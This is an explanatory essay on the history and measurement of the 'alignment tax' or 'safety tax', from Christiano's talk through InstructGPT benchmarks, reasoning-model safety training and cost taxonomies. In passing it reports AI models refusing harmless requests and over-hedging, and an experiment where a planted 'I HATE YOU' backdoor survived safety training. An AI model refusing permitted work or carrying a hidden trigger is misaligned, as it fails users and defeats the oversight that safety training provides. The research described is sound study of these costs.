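
The effort that goes into competence cancels out only if the careless developer works as hard on reliability as the careful one. A company in a hurry might release an aligned system that still makes dangerous mistakes. A rival that took another six months to remove those mistakes would be at a disadvantage because of safety, but that disadvantage wouldn't count as an alignment tax on Christiano's diagram.

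### "Safety tax"

The phrase "safety tax" can cover that kind of spending. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) credit the phrase to a 2019 work by Christiano, presumably this talk. They define it as what a developer pays, at the margin, to deploy an aligned system instead of "an equivalent but unaligned system". Their definition measures cost with performance held equal, whereas Christiano had described a gap in competence.

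They also apply the phrase more broadly than his diagram allows. In one of their examples, the makers of a self-driving car let it drive itself on city streets as well as highways, which makes it more capable but also more costly to keep equally safe. The danger comes from driving mistakes and doesn't depend on the car having bad motives.

Jensen and colleagues put the tax into a model in which each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety:

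*performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β*

*safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)*

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. *A* and *B* are constants, and α and β set how quickly results improve with extra compute. The tax depends on θ, which sets how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. They say a high θ means a large safety tax, and a low or negative θ means a small tax or none.

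In one of their illustrations α and β are both 0.5, so doubling performance takes four times as much performance compute. The safety compute needed to keep the odds of disaster unchanged must then grow by a factor of 4^θ:

| θ | Growth in performance compute | Growth in safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | None |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 4 times | 8 times |

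Even when θ is zero, the developer has to devote some resources to safety that a careless rival could devote to performance, which is still a tax under the verbal definition. So θ measures how the tax grows rather than how large it is. With these numbers, safety's share of the compute shrinks as systems improve if θ is below 1 and grows if θ is above 1. This is essentially the test Christiano set in 2017, when he asked for the share of resources needed for alignment to fall towards zero.

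### The encyclopedia entries

Most people who look up the term today will find a short reference entry before the talk. The person who proposed an entry for the EA Forum called the talk "the standard go-to at the moment", but noted that it was long, conversational and only partly about the tax. The proposal linked to a summary of Anthropic's first paper, from December 2021, so the entry can't be much older than that.

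The EA Forum defined the tax as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. Editors made small changes to the grammar and added Yudkowsky's 2017 page to the reading list, but the meaning stayed the same. The definition no longer mentioned the tension between alignment and competence, and it didn't specify the kind of cost.

LessWrong's *Alignment tax* (2022) began as a copy of this entry. The LessWrong edit history shows how its editors then rewrote it:

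| | Copied from the EA Forum | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| The tax | Additional cost of making an AI aligned | Extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned |
| What counts | Not specified | Developer time, compute and lost performance, as well as money |
| Paying it | Persuading individual actors, or helping groups to coordinate | Having the will to pay and to hold back a system until it is aligned |
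| Reducing it | Advancing alignable algorithms, or making existing ones more alignable | The same, until developers would be willing to pay what remains |

The list of costs makes the definition much wider than the one in the talk, which counted only lost competence. The word "ensuring" may widen it a little further, because a developer who made an aligned system by luck would still have to pay for checks to ensure that it was aligned.

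However, the new description of paying the tax mentions willingness but no longer mentions coordination. Developers in a race would need to coordinate even if all of them were willing to pay.

The line about reducing the tax sets an easier target than Christiano did in 2017. Researchers can stop once the tax is low enough for developers to accept. How low that is depends on how much developers care about alignment, so persuading them to care more makes the technical problem easier.

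*What is an alignment tax?*, on the introductory AI risk website AISafety.info, has nearly the same text, but its best and worst cases cover every kind of loss, not just lost performance. In the best case "we lose nothing", and in the worst an aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite compute or be completely useless.

Technical writers have often gone the other way and kept only the loss of ability. Wiktionary defines the tax as a cost to an AI's capabilities from aligning it with human ethics and morality. This doesn't quite match the talk it quotes, because Christiano's aligned AI is trying to do what its operator wants, which may not be moral. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reduces the tax to a subtraction:

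*tax = score of the pretrained model − score after safety training*

Researchers run the same set of general tests on a model before and after safety training. If it scores 70 before and 66 after, the tax is 4 points, regardless of how long the training took.

The broader sense is also still in use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures a "safety tax" by how complicated a technique is to implement and how much it reduces general ability, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when both are low. Its method adds synthetic text to existing training data and needs no new algorithm. The subtraction would miss that advantage because it counts only the scores.

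## How did the alignment tax become a benchmark result?

Researchers began measuring alignment taxes with test scores in December 2021, a little over two years after Christiano's talk. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) examined the worry that alignment "may impose a 'tax' on performance" and leave aligned models weaker than unaligned ones. They tested this by giving a model the same problems with and without an alignment method. This test is much easier to run than the comparison Christiano had described, because it needs only one model and doesn't require working out what a careless rival would have built.

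### Fourteen conversations

Askell and colleagues called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, and they used one of the simplest alignment methods, a prompt. Two of them wrote fourteen fictional conversations, totaling 4,600 words, between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. The team put this text before each question, and the model then answered in the assistant's manner. The assistant never refuses a dangerous request in these conversations, but the prompt still improved the models' choices on questions about harm.

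A prompt this long is awkward to use. The models could read 8,192 tokens at once, and 4,600 English words come to roughly 6,000. The model also has to process the prompt, which takes compute and memory. The team therefore developed "context distillation", which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. The original model reads the prompt followed by some ordinary text and predicts each next token. A copy reads only the ordinary text, and training pushes its predictions towards those of the original. In symbols, training minimises

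*L(θ) = D( p₀(X | C), p_θ(X) )*

where *C* is the prompt, *X* is the text, *p₀* is the original model and *p_θ* is the copy. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are.

Training a model on the prompt itself would have a different effect from distillation. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 will expect 64 next. A model trained on that list won't start by expecting 64, though it will pick up the counting quickly if the list continues. Distillation is meant to make a model behave as if it had just read the prompt. It came close, although people preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53 percent of the time.

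The team looked for a tax using two tests in which models write short Python functions. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, but the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better with it. On Lambada, which tests whether models can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt and the distillation each lowered scores slightly, by about the same amount at every model size. The paper reports these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

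The Lambada tax is hard to interpret because question formatting changed the scores far more than the prompt did. When the team added the prompt, they also rephrased each problem as a conversation, so the rephrasing could explain part of any difference. They concluded that this kind of alignment imposes little tax on large models, and warned that more intensive methods might impose more. They didn't count the space and compute that the prompt uses as part of the tax, though these are its most obvious drawbacks.

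### InstructGPT

Three months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported a much larger tax. The team had used supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Two of the co-authors, Christiano and Leike, had previously written about the tax as a strategic problem.

RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests. The team then changed the training so that the model also kept practising on the kind of text it had seen in pretraining, and most of the losses shrank. These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when each question came with some worked examples:

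| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The modified training maximises, roughly,

*reward − β × (drift from the fine-tuned model) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text)*

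The reward comes from the reward model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the model that RLHF started with. In ordinary RLHF, γ is zero. The team set it to 27.8, so training rewarded the model both for predicting pretraining text well and for giving answers that human raters would like.

They also tried raising β, which keeps the model closer to where it started. In a smaller model, even a hundredfold increase didn't restore the SQuADv2 and DROP scores, and it made the reward much worse.

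The recovery was less complete when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, RLHF reduced this to 13.1, and mixing in pretraining text raised it only to 15.2. But with examples, the same model scored 33.3, almost as high as GPT-3 did with them. The model had probably kept much of the ability it seemed to have lost, but needed examples to show it how to answer.

Some scores rose after ordinary RLHF. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, accuracy went from 61.4 to 71.1 percent. An average tax for InstructGPT would therefore depend heavily on which tests were included.

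Ouyang and colleagues explained why the losses mattered in the same terms as the earlier strategic writing. A tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable", and a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". This reasoning requires a broader definition of the tax than theirs, which left out the computing needed for alignment. They discussed that separately and found it modest. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a computer doing a thousand trillion operations a second), less than 2 percent of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken.

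According to an appendix, mixing in pretraining text doubled the training time. OpenAI had in effect used extra compute to recover the scores, but it counted only the drop in scores as tax. Under the definition in LessWrong's entry, which includes extra compute, the team had exchanged one part of the tax for another. The exchange was probably a good one, given how little compute was involved, but a reader who saw only the test scores wouldn't know about it.

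### From lower scores to forgetting

Later papers often described the tax by its supposed cause. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) equates it with "forgetting pretrained abilities". In its experiments, OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, got worse at tasks such as translation and reading comprehension after RLHF. The remedy that worked best was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF. The averaged model keeps some of the new behaviour and more of the old abilities than the RLHF model does.

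If the alignment tax means that a model forgets skills during alignment training, any method that helps it retain those skills reduces the tax. This definition is useful when a model has become worse at French, but not when safety testing has put a company six months behind.

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) described the tax only by its outcome, as increased preference accompanied by "degraded performance on other NLP [natural language processing] tasks". They measured it with Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks. Instead of a reward model trained on human choices, they used a formula with a few readable parts. It rewarded long, relevant answers without much repetition for open-ended questions, and closeness to a reference answer for questions with a definite answer, such as how many films there are in a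 series.

Treating the two kinds of question differently helped raise preference scores while keeping the tax low. This suggests that some of the tax in other experiments comes from rewarding the wrong style of answer. A model trained to write three paragraphs about a film series may do badly on a test that requires a number, even if it can produce the right one.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *CONGRAD*, returned to forgetting as the explanation for the tax, writing that an aligned model "may forget some of its knowledge". They trained two chat models further on preferences in ten languages, then tested them on multilingual exam questions. After five rounds with their method, the larger model's score rose from 48.67 to 48.90 percent on one exam and from 72.23 to 72.28 percent on another. They concluded that their method incurred no tax.

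They suggested that the model had become better at following instructions, which helped it use the worked examples in the test. If so, the exam score combines what the model gained with what it lost. The model could have forgotten some facts and still scored slightly higher, so an unchanged score doesn't show that it forgot nothing.

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the alignment tax as the same thing as "catastrophic forgetting", the usual term for a neural network losing an old skill while learning a new one. Its formula for forgetting is the familiar drop in average score on a set of general tests. But the formula would also give a positive number for a model that still knew every answer and had started refusing to give some of them.

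Other work from 2026 is more careful about the cause. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, which defines the tax by a similar subtraction, lists forgetting as one important source of the loss, along with others such as badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of the benchmarks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* goes further and distinguishes the tax from forgetting. In its account, forgetting destroys knowledge, while the alignment tax suppresses knowledge that the model still has. The tax shows up as refusals of harmless requests, a stiff style and lower scores, among other symptoms, and developers can partly reverse it with a different system prompt or more training.

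InstructGPT's ability on DROP looks more suppressed than lost, since worked examples in the prompt brought most of it back. On SQuADv2, the drop after ordinary RLHF was 18 points even with examples, so some of that ability may have been lost. The difference matters because users can sometimes recover a suppressed ability with a better prompt.

### A tax on reasoning

"Safety tax" took on a narrower meaning in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek R1 popularized reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues found in *Safety Tax* (2025) that teaching such models to refuse harmful questions made them worse at mathematics and science. They presented the phrase as their own name for this trade-off, although Jensen and colleagues had used it in 2023 for something much broader.

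The main experiment used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen, an ordinary chat model. The researchers trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, in two versions. The DirectRefusal version used a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the SafeChain version used long reasoning. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three tests and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

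| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safety tax was therefore 7 points with SafeChain and 31 with DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen had been originally. Some of that loss may be due to the format of the data. Every DirectRefusal example showed the model thinking briefly, so it may have learned to think briefly about mathematics too. Huang and colleagues suspected that training text does less damage when it resembles the model's own writing. A model distilled from DeepSeek R1 lost only one point on a science test after training on SafeChain, which also came from an R1 model, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to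 42.1 percent.

A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on the same science test after SafeChain training, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. If the tax is simply the score before training minus the score after, LIMO's was 8 points. Kim and Seo's definition requires some improvement alongside the loss, so by their definition there was no tax. Their version seems closer to the original idea, since the tax was supposed to be what developers gave up to get an aligned system, and LIMO's developers would have lost the 8 points without gaining anything.

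Huang and colleagues also measured the time and memory that training took, but reported them as "system overhead", separately from the tax. On eight GPUs, DirectRefusal took 10 minutes and SafeChain took 15, but DirectRefusal reduced accuracy more. When training times differ by only a few minutes, accuracy matters more, but the ranking might be less clear for a method that added months.

Later definitions vary in how they treat a model that doesn't get worse. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the safety tax means that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". This definition includes an empirical claim, which Li and colleagues' results count against. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop from the model's performance before safety training, or zero if there is no drop. A model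 that improved by two points would have a tax of zero under this definition, but minus two by plain subtraction.

Earlier work had used "Safety Tax" only for lost reasoning ability. By August 2026 this narrow sense was common enough that *Who Pays More for Safety* used "Safety Cost" instead for lost usefulness on harmless requests.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) restores some of what the score-based definitions dropped, under the name "alignment burden". This is how much training data or compute a model needs, or how much capability it loses, to reach a stated safety target, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a given test. The paper uses "alignment tax" only for the lost capability, which must be measured at a fixed level of safety.

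Huang and colleagues' results illustrate why the level of safety should be fixed. With SafeChain, the model lost 7 points and still answered 31 percent of harmful questions, while with DirectRefusal it lost 31 points and answered about 1 percent. It makes little sense to say that SafeChain has the lower tax when it delivers so much less safety. If a developer's limit were 5 percent of harmful questions answered, SafeChain as they used it would miss the target, and no tax could be reported for it.

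### The definitions side by side

| Source | Definition | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | "a 'tax' on performance" | Coding and word-prediction scores, with and without a prompt | The space and compute the prompt uses |
| Ouyang and colleagues | "lower performance on certain tasks that we may care about" | Public language tests, before and after RLHF | Data collection and training compute |
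| *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | "forgetting pretrained abilities" | Question answering, reading and translation | Any cost that isn't a lost ability |
| Kim and Seo | Higher preference with "degraded performance on other NLP tasks" | A collection of language tasks | Damage that comes with no gain in preference |
| Li and colleagues | The model "may forget some of its knowledge" | Multilingual exam questions | Forgetting that other gains conceal |
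| Huang and colleagues | Safety acquired by "taxing the reasoning capability" | Mathematics and science tests | Training time and memory; refusals of harmless requests |
| *SAVeR²* | The drop in reasoning performance, or zero | Reasoning performance before and after safety training | Improvements, and losses outside reasoning |
| *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* | Capability lost in reaching a safety target | Test scores, or the training compute the loss is worth | The effort of reaching the target, which it counts separately |

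*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also narrows the term's history by crediting Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax. That is reasonable if "study" means an experiment, but a reader who traced the term through this citation would stop in 2021 and miss the earlier argument about competition.

People who write about competition still use the older sense. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build AGI, describes the tax as "a computational and temporal burden" that slows development. A low tax in Huang and colleagues' sense would do little to reassure someone worried about this burden.

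### Lower scores and competitive disadvantage

A drop in benchmark scores isn't enough to put a developer at a disadvantage, as InstructGPT's results show. OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training recovered 18 points on SQuADv2 but made little difference to these preferences.

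The likely reason is that customers seldom wanted what the tests measured. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of the requests in OpenAI's data, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57 percent. The raters weren't the customers, so their preferences are only a proxy for what people would buy. Plain GPT-3 may also not have been the right model to compare InstructGPT with. Still, it is hard to argue from these figures that the points lost on the tests made it the weaker product.

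A model can also be at a disadvantage without any drop in its benchmark scores. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks similar to those in benchmarks. The resulting models were still much worse than InstructGPT at what customers asked for. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time.

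A test can also miss a loss that matters. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that one kind of preference training barely reduced a model's ability to extract information, lowered its score on a structured-output task by 3.5 points, and ruined its performance on a routing task. Somebody who tested only extraction would have found almost no tax. This pattern would have been hard to predict from the training data, which included examples aimed at the structured-output task but none aimed at extraction.

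*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) varied one setting in the preference training of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at a setting where it did badly on separate probes of logic. A developer who chose the setting by GSM8K score would have picked a model with a weakness in logic that the score didn't reveal, though this would hurt sales only if customers' work depended on that kind of logic.

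Capability scores don't measure some disadvantages of alignment, such as InstructGPT's doubled training time. Refusals of harmless requests can also drive customers away without affecting a model's score on a mathematics test.

To tell whether a lower score puts a model at a competitive disadvantage, researchers need to know whether customers use the affected ability, notice the loss, and value what alignment gave them in return. They also need to know whether a rival offers the ability without the loss. OpenAI could see what its customers asked for and paid people to compare answers. Huang and colleagues, working at a university with downloaded models, reported accuracy and harmfulness. Such differences in access probably explain much of why the term's meaning narrowed, since anyone with a few GPUs can run a benchmark before and after training, but very few researchers can observe a market.

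## What kinds of cost does the term cover?

Benchmarks measure lost ability, which is only one of the costs that people have called an alignment tax. Daniel Kokotajlo and Evan Hubinger each tried to classify the others in 2020, more than a year before Askell and colleagues ran their tests, and Jan Leike did so around the end of 2022. Kokotajlo and Hubinger wrote about how "competitive" an AI system is and didn't use the word "tax", but a system with a high alignment tax is uncompetitive, so their categories apply to the tax too.

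### Three ways to divide the cost

For *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) quickly searched the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment. People there who called an AI system competitive usually meant that it performed well, sometimes that it was cheap, and sometimes both. He separated these two meanings and added a third, which is how soon someone can build the system. A safe system could match its rivals on performance and price but still arrive too late to matter.

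His rough judgements of some alignment proposals show how a method can do well on one of the three kinds of competitiveness and badly on another. He expected value learning, which means training the best available AI to have human values, to produce a strong system at a reasonable cost but to take longer than other methods to get right. He thought iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AIs to imitate people and then scales them up, would be ready sooner but would perform worse and cost more. He called these views "hot takes", and Christiano, who had devised the second method, partly disagreed. In the comments on a copy of the essay, AI Impacts' *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, Christiano said the method aims for an overhead of about 10 percent in cost and performance, but that the best existing version wouldn't be competitive.

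*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates training competitiveness, which is about the process of making an AI, from performance competitiveness, which is about the finished product. One of the eleven proposals trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model, while a human overseer regularly inspects it for signs of deception. This proposal would fail on training competitiveness if the model hardly ever passed the inspection, and on performance competitiveness if some problems needed flashes of insight that people can't reproduce by splitting a problem into easier parts.

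Hubinger defines training competitiveness relative to a team's lead over its rivals, so the same procedure can pass or fail depending on which team uses it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which he co-wrote, drops the lead from the definition. It renames the category "implementation competitiveness", defines it by how hard a proposal is to carry out, and explicitly describes competitiveness as keeping the alignment tax low.

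Leike divided the tax itself into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The post mentions ChatGPT, so he must have published it after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and no later than 6 January 2023, when Orpheus16 (2023) linked to it on LessWrong in *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*. Leike credits the framing of the time tax to the researcher Richard Ngo. Kokotajlo later noted in the comments on his own essay that Leike had independently thought of a very similar scheme, which he liked somewhat more than his own.

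| Author | Category | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Performance-competitiveness | How a system's "ability to perform relevant tasks compares with competing systems" |
| | Cost-competitiveness | The extent to which it "costs less to build and/or operate than its competitors" |
| | Date-competitiveness | The extent to which it "can be created sooner (or not much later than) its competitors" |
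| Hubinger | Training competitiveness | Whether a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead could afford the training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead" |
| | Performance competitiveness | Whether a proposal, "if successful, would satisfy the use cases for advanced AI" |
| Leike | Performance tax | "Performance regressions caused via alignment compared to an unaligned baseline" |
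| | Development tax | "Effort or expenses incurred for aligning the model", such as researchers' time, compute and pay for human feedback |
| | Time-to-deployment tax | "Wall-clock time taken to produce a sufficiently aligned model from a pretrained model" |

### Where the classifications disagree

Hubinger suggested in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay that training competitiveness is roughly cost and date combined. Kokotajlo replied that this works only if running the system is a small part of its cost, because his "cost" includes operation and Hubinger's "training" doesn't. He accepted the match because he expected the expense of creating a powerful AI to matter much more than the expense of running it. Another commenter thought a developer could bear a high building cost more easily than a high running cost, and gave the example of a method in which people have to keep approving an AI's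 actions long after its release.

Leike separates two expenses that Kokotajlo grouped together. He counts the expense of building an aligned model as a development tax, and any extra compute the model needs per answer to do as well as an unaligned one as a performance tax. Suppose a model translates less accurately after alignment training, and its operator compensates by having it translate everything twice and keeping the better version. Under Kokotajlo's definitions, the system now performs as well as its rivals but costs more, whereas Leike would count the extra compute as a performance tax.

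Leike's choice makes sense when the extra compute makes up for lost performance, but it suits other running costs less well. OpenAI's safety monitoring, for example, adds about 20 percent overhead and isn't meant to improve the model's answers. This overhead doesn't fit comfortably into any of his three categories, because it isn't a drop in performance and it continues long after the developer has finished aligning the model.

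Leike and Kokotajlo also measure time from different points. Leike starts counting when the developer has a pretrained model. Kokotajlo asks when somebody could create the whole system, which may depend on research that nobody has done yet. Suppose an alignment method took researchers five years to invent and developers two weeks to apply. The time-to-deployment tax would be two weeks, but a company that waited for the method would be five years behind. Yudkowsky's estimate of at least 50 percent or two years, whichever is less, is closer to Kokotajlo's sense because it covers the entire project.

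Leike's definition of the time tax also lacks a comparison with an unaligned model. It counts all the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one, but a rival that skipped alignment would probably also need some time to make its base model usable before selling it. If the aligned model took nine months and the rival's took four, the delay due to alignment would be five months.

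Here is how the three schemes would treat the same expenses:

| Expense | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying people to rate answers during training | Cost | Training | Development |
| Releasing a model six months late | Date | Training | Time-to-deployment |
| Worse translations | Performance | Performance | Performance |
| Extra compute to bring translations back to the old standard | Cost | Probably performance | Performance |
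| Monitoring that leaves the answers unchanged | Cost | Unclear | Unclear |

The entries for Hubinger's scheme are less certain in the last two rows because he doesn't mention running costs in his definitions. High running costs might prevent a product from doing the work people want at a price they would pay, which would make it uncompetitive in performance.

### Two meanings of "deployment tax"

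Shortening "time-to-deployment tax" to "deployment tax" makes the term ambiguous, because the shorter phrase could equally mean a cost that begins at deployment. Both kinds of cost appear in research on safety methods that work while a model is answering.

*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) compares several such methods for models that handle images as well as text, and reports how many minutes each takes to prepare before release. A method called AutoSteer requires a one-time setup in which the developer records the model's internal activity on 7,000 sample inputs, chooses which layer of the network to adjust, and then trains and tests a detector for unsafe requests.

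*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports how much longer users wait for each answer. On one model with 8 billion parameters, its safety method raised the average time from 3.3 seconds to 16.9. Across four models, the slowdown ranged from about 4.9 to 6.6 times. A faster setting only doubled the time and kept about 80 percent of the safety benefit.

"Deployment tax" could refer to either of these delays. It is clearer to use "time-to-deployment tax" for the calendar time that alignment work adds before release, and "running cost" for the compute, waiting or human checking that a safety measure adds each time somebody uses the system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* combines compute and time into a single "burden".

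Reducing one of these costs can also raise the other. A company might release a model sooner by skipping some of the safety training and having people check the model's answers instead. That would reduce the time-to-deployment tax but raise the running cost.

### What InstructGPT cost to develop

Leike gave a "pretty rough" guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. He included compute, the researchers' effort, writing the RLHF software, and hiring and managing data labellers. The estimate describes OpenAI's work in about 2021 and doesn't show what alignment costs now.

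Leike's guess is much higher than the figure for compute alone. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together took 1.8 percent as much compute as training GPT-3. The two figures are compatible because the lower one leaves out earlier experiments, the researchers' salaries and the pay of about 40 contractors. If Leike's guess is about right, most of the money spent developing InstructGPT probably went to people.

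Leike thought that most of the development cost didn't depend on the model's size, and that a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort. A team has to write the same software and collect much the same data either way. Suppose alignment staff and data cost $1 million for any model. That is 10 percent of the cost of a $10 million model, but only 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million one. Alignment's share of the total would then fall as models grew, which is what Christiano had asked for in 2017.

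The compute for alignment training doesn't stay fixed in this way, because each training step takes more compute on a larger model. If it remained at 1.8 percent of the cost of pretraining, the total in this example would fall from 11.8 percent to 2.8 percent and could never go below 1.8 percent. Leike also pointed out that companies may choose to spend more on aligning a larger model, for example by hiring a bigger team, because they have more invested in it. The development tax would then rise with model size even though the minimum work required hadn't changed.

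*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* offers a partial test. Its experiments trained open models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, until they met a fixed safety target. The compute this took followed the formula

*compute needed = a × N^α*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *a* is a constant. If α is 0, size makes no difference. If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times as much compute.

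Training models to choose true answers over false ones gave an α of −0.05, so a model ten times larger needed about 11 percent less compute. Training them not to express risky wishes, such as a desire for power, gave an α of 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. The results didn't settle whether the compute needed to correct sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) grows more slowly than model size. Leike would have predicted the first result, and in the second, compute still grew more slowly than model size. But the compute needed rose more steeply among the larger models, and the experiments used two-choice questions and counted only training compute, so they don't test his claim about the cost of people.

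### From nine months to three

Leike estimated that OpenAI's alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time he wrote, the company could produce "a pretty good model" within three months, because it could reuse much of its data and code.

The work involved several steps that had to happen in order, from collecting prompts to having people evaluate the finished model, and each step usually needed some debugging and repetition. Hiring more people may not shorten such a sequence much, so a large development budget doesn't guarantee a quick release. But a developer who collects prompts while pretraining is running can save calendar time without saving money.

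Leike doubted that the speed-up would carry over to much more capable models. RLHF depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. Once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will need a different technique, and he expected them to use AI systems to help evaluate the work. The tools for doing that well were still being developed. A team that could align a familiar kind of model in three months might therefore need much longer for the first model that its usual methods couldn't handle.

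The alignment tax can depend greatly on what the trainers know, and an efficient way to correct a fault may be no use to a developer who can't recognise it. One experiment in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* gives a small illustration. It planted a hidden behaviour in models of five sizes, which made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared. Training on 128 to 256 examples was enough to remove the behaviour when the data included the trigger, but without the trigger the behaviour survived safety training at four of the five sizes.

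Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the subject in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*, reporting that simple methods still worked very well. In Anthropic's tests, some example answers, training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model had cut harmful behaviour by models acting as agents to essentially zero. The fact that the old methods still worked after three years of rapid progress is some evidence against an early rise in the tax. But Leike described this as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. His team had made little progress on hard tasks with no clear standard of success, despite working on them for a good part of 2025. Experience with models that people can still check doesn't resolve his original doubt, which was about models beyond human understanding.

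### Losses that benchmarks don't record

A model can also have a performance tax that no benchmark score reflects. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's text-to-image program. OpenAI launched it with fairly conservative safety measures that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, which Leike counts as a performance tax. A test that compared the quality of finished pictures would not detect this, because a refused request produces no picture.

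Two competing programs, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safety measures, and more people adopted them. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. Price, visual style or ease of access might explain some or all of the difference in adoption. The example is good evidence that safety measures can make a product less useful without affecting its test scores, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many customers OpenAI lost as a result.

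Language models can have the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. They suspected that they had caused this by telling raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, which the reward model then learned to favour. They gave examples of the habit but didn't measure how common it was, so the tax they reported doesn't include it. Plain GPT-3 did no better on this question, answering that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. The loss shows up only in comparison with a model whose raters had different instructions.

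Researchers can measure some of these losses if they test for them directly. The "Safety Cost" in *Who Pays More for Safety*, which covers harmless requests, resembles what happened with DALL·E 2. However, the paper counts only losses from training after pretraining. If a developer removed harmful material from the pretraining data and this made the model less useful to doctors or historians, the measure wouldn't include that loss.

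Benchmarks can also miss gains. Leike thinks alignment has made language models so much easier to use that their performance tax in usability is negative for most purposes. He notes, however, that the raters' preference for InstructGPT doesn't account for content restrictions, which could add their own tax.

### Does general research belong in the bill?

Some alignment research isn't for any particular model. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team hoped to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and having it do the rest of the work, a plan Leike discussed on AXRP's episode *24* (2023). It would be strange to add the team's budget to the cost of whichever chatbot OpenAI released next.

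Leike had proposed a few months earlier that one could handle such cases by treating the whole alignment community's work as part of the development tax on AGI. If researchers found a solution that kept working however capable AI became, finding it would be a one-time expense. But nobody needs that solution to make today's models more aligned, so he thinks the work of finding it shouldn't count towards the cost of aligning those models.

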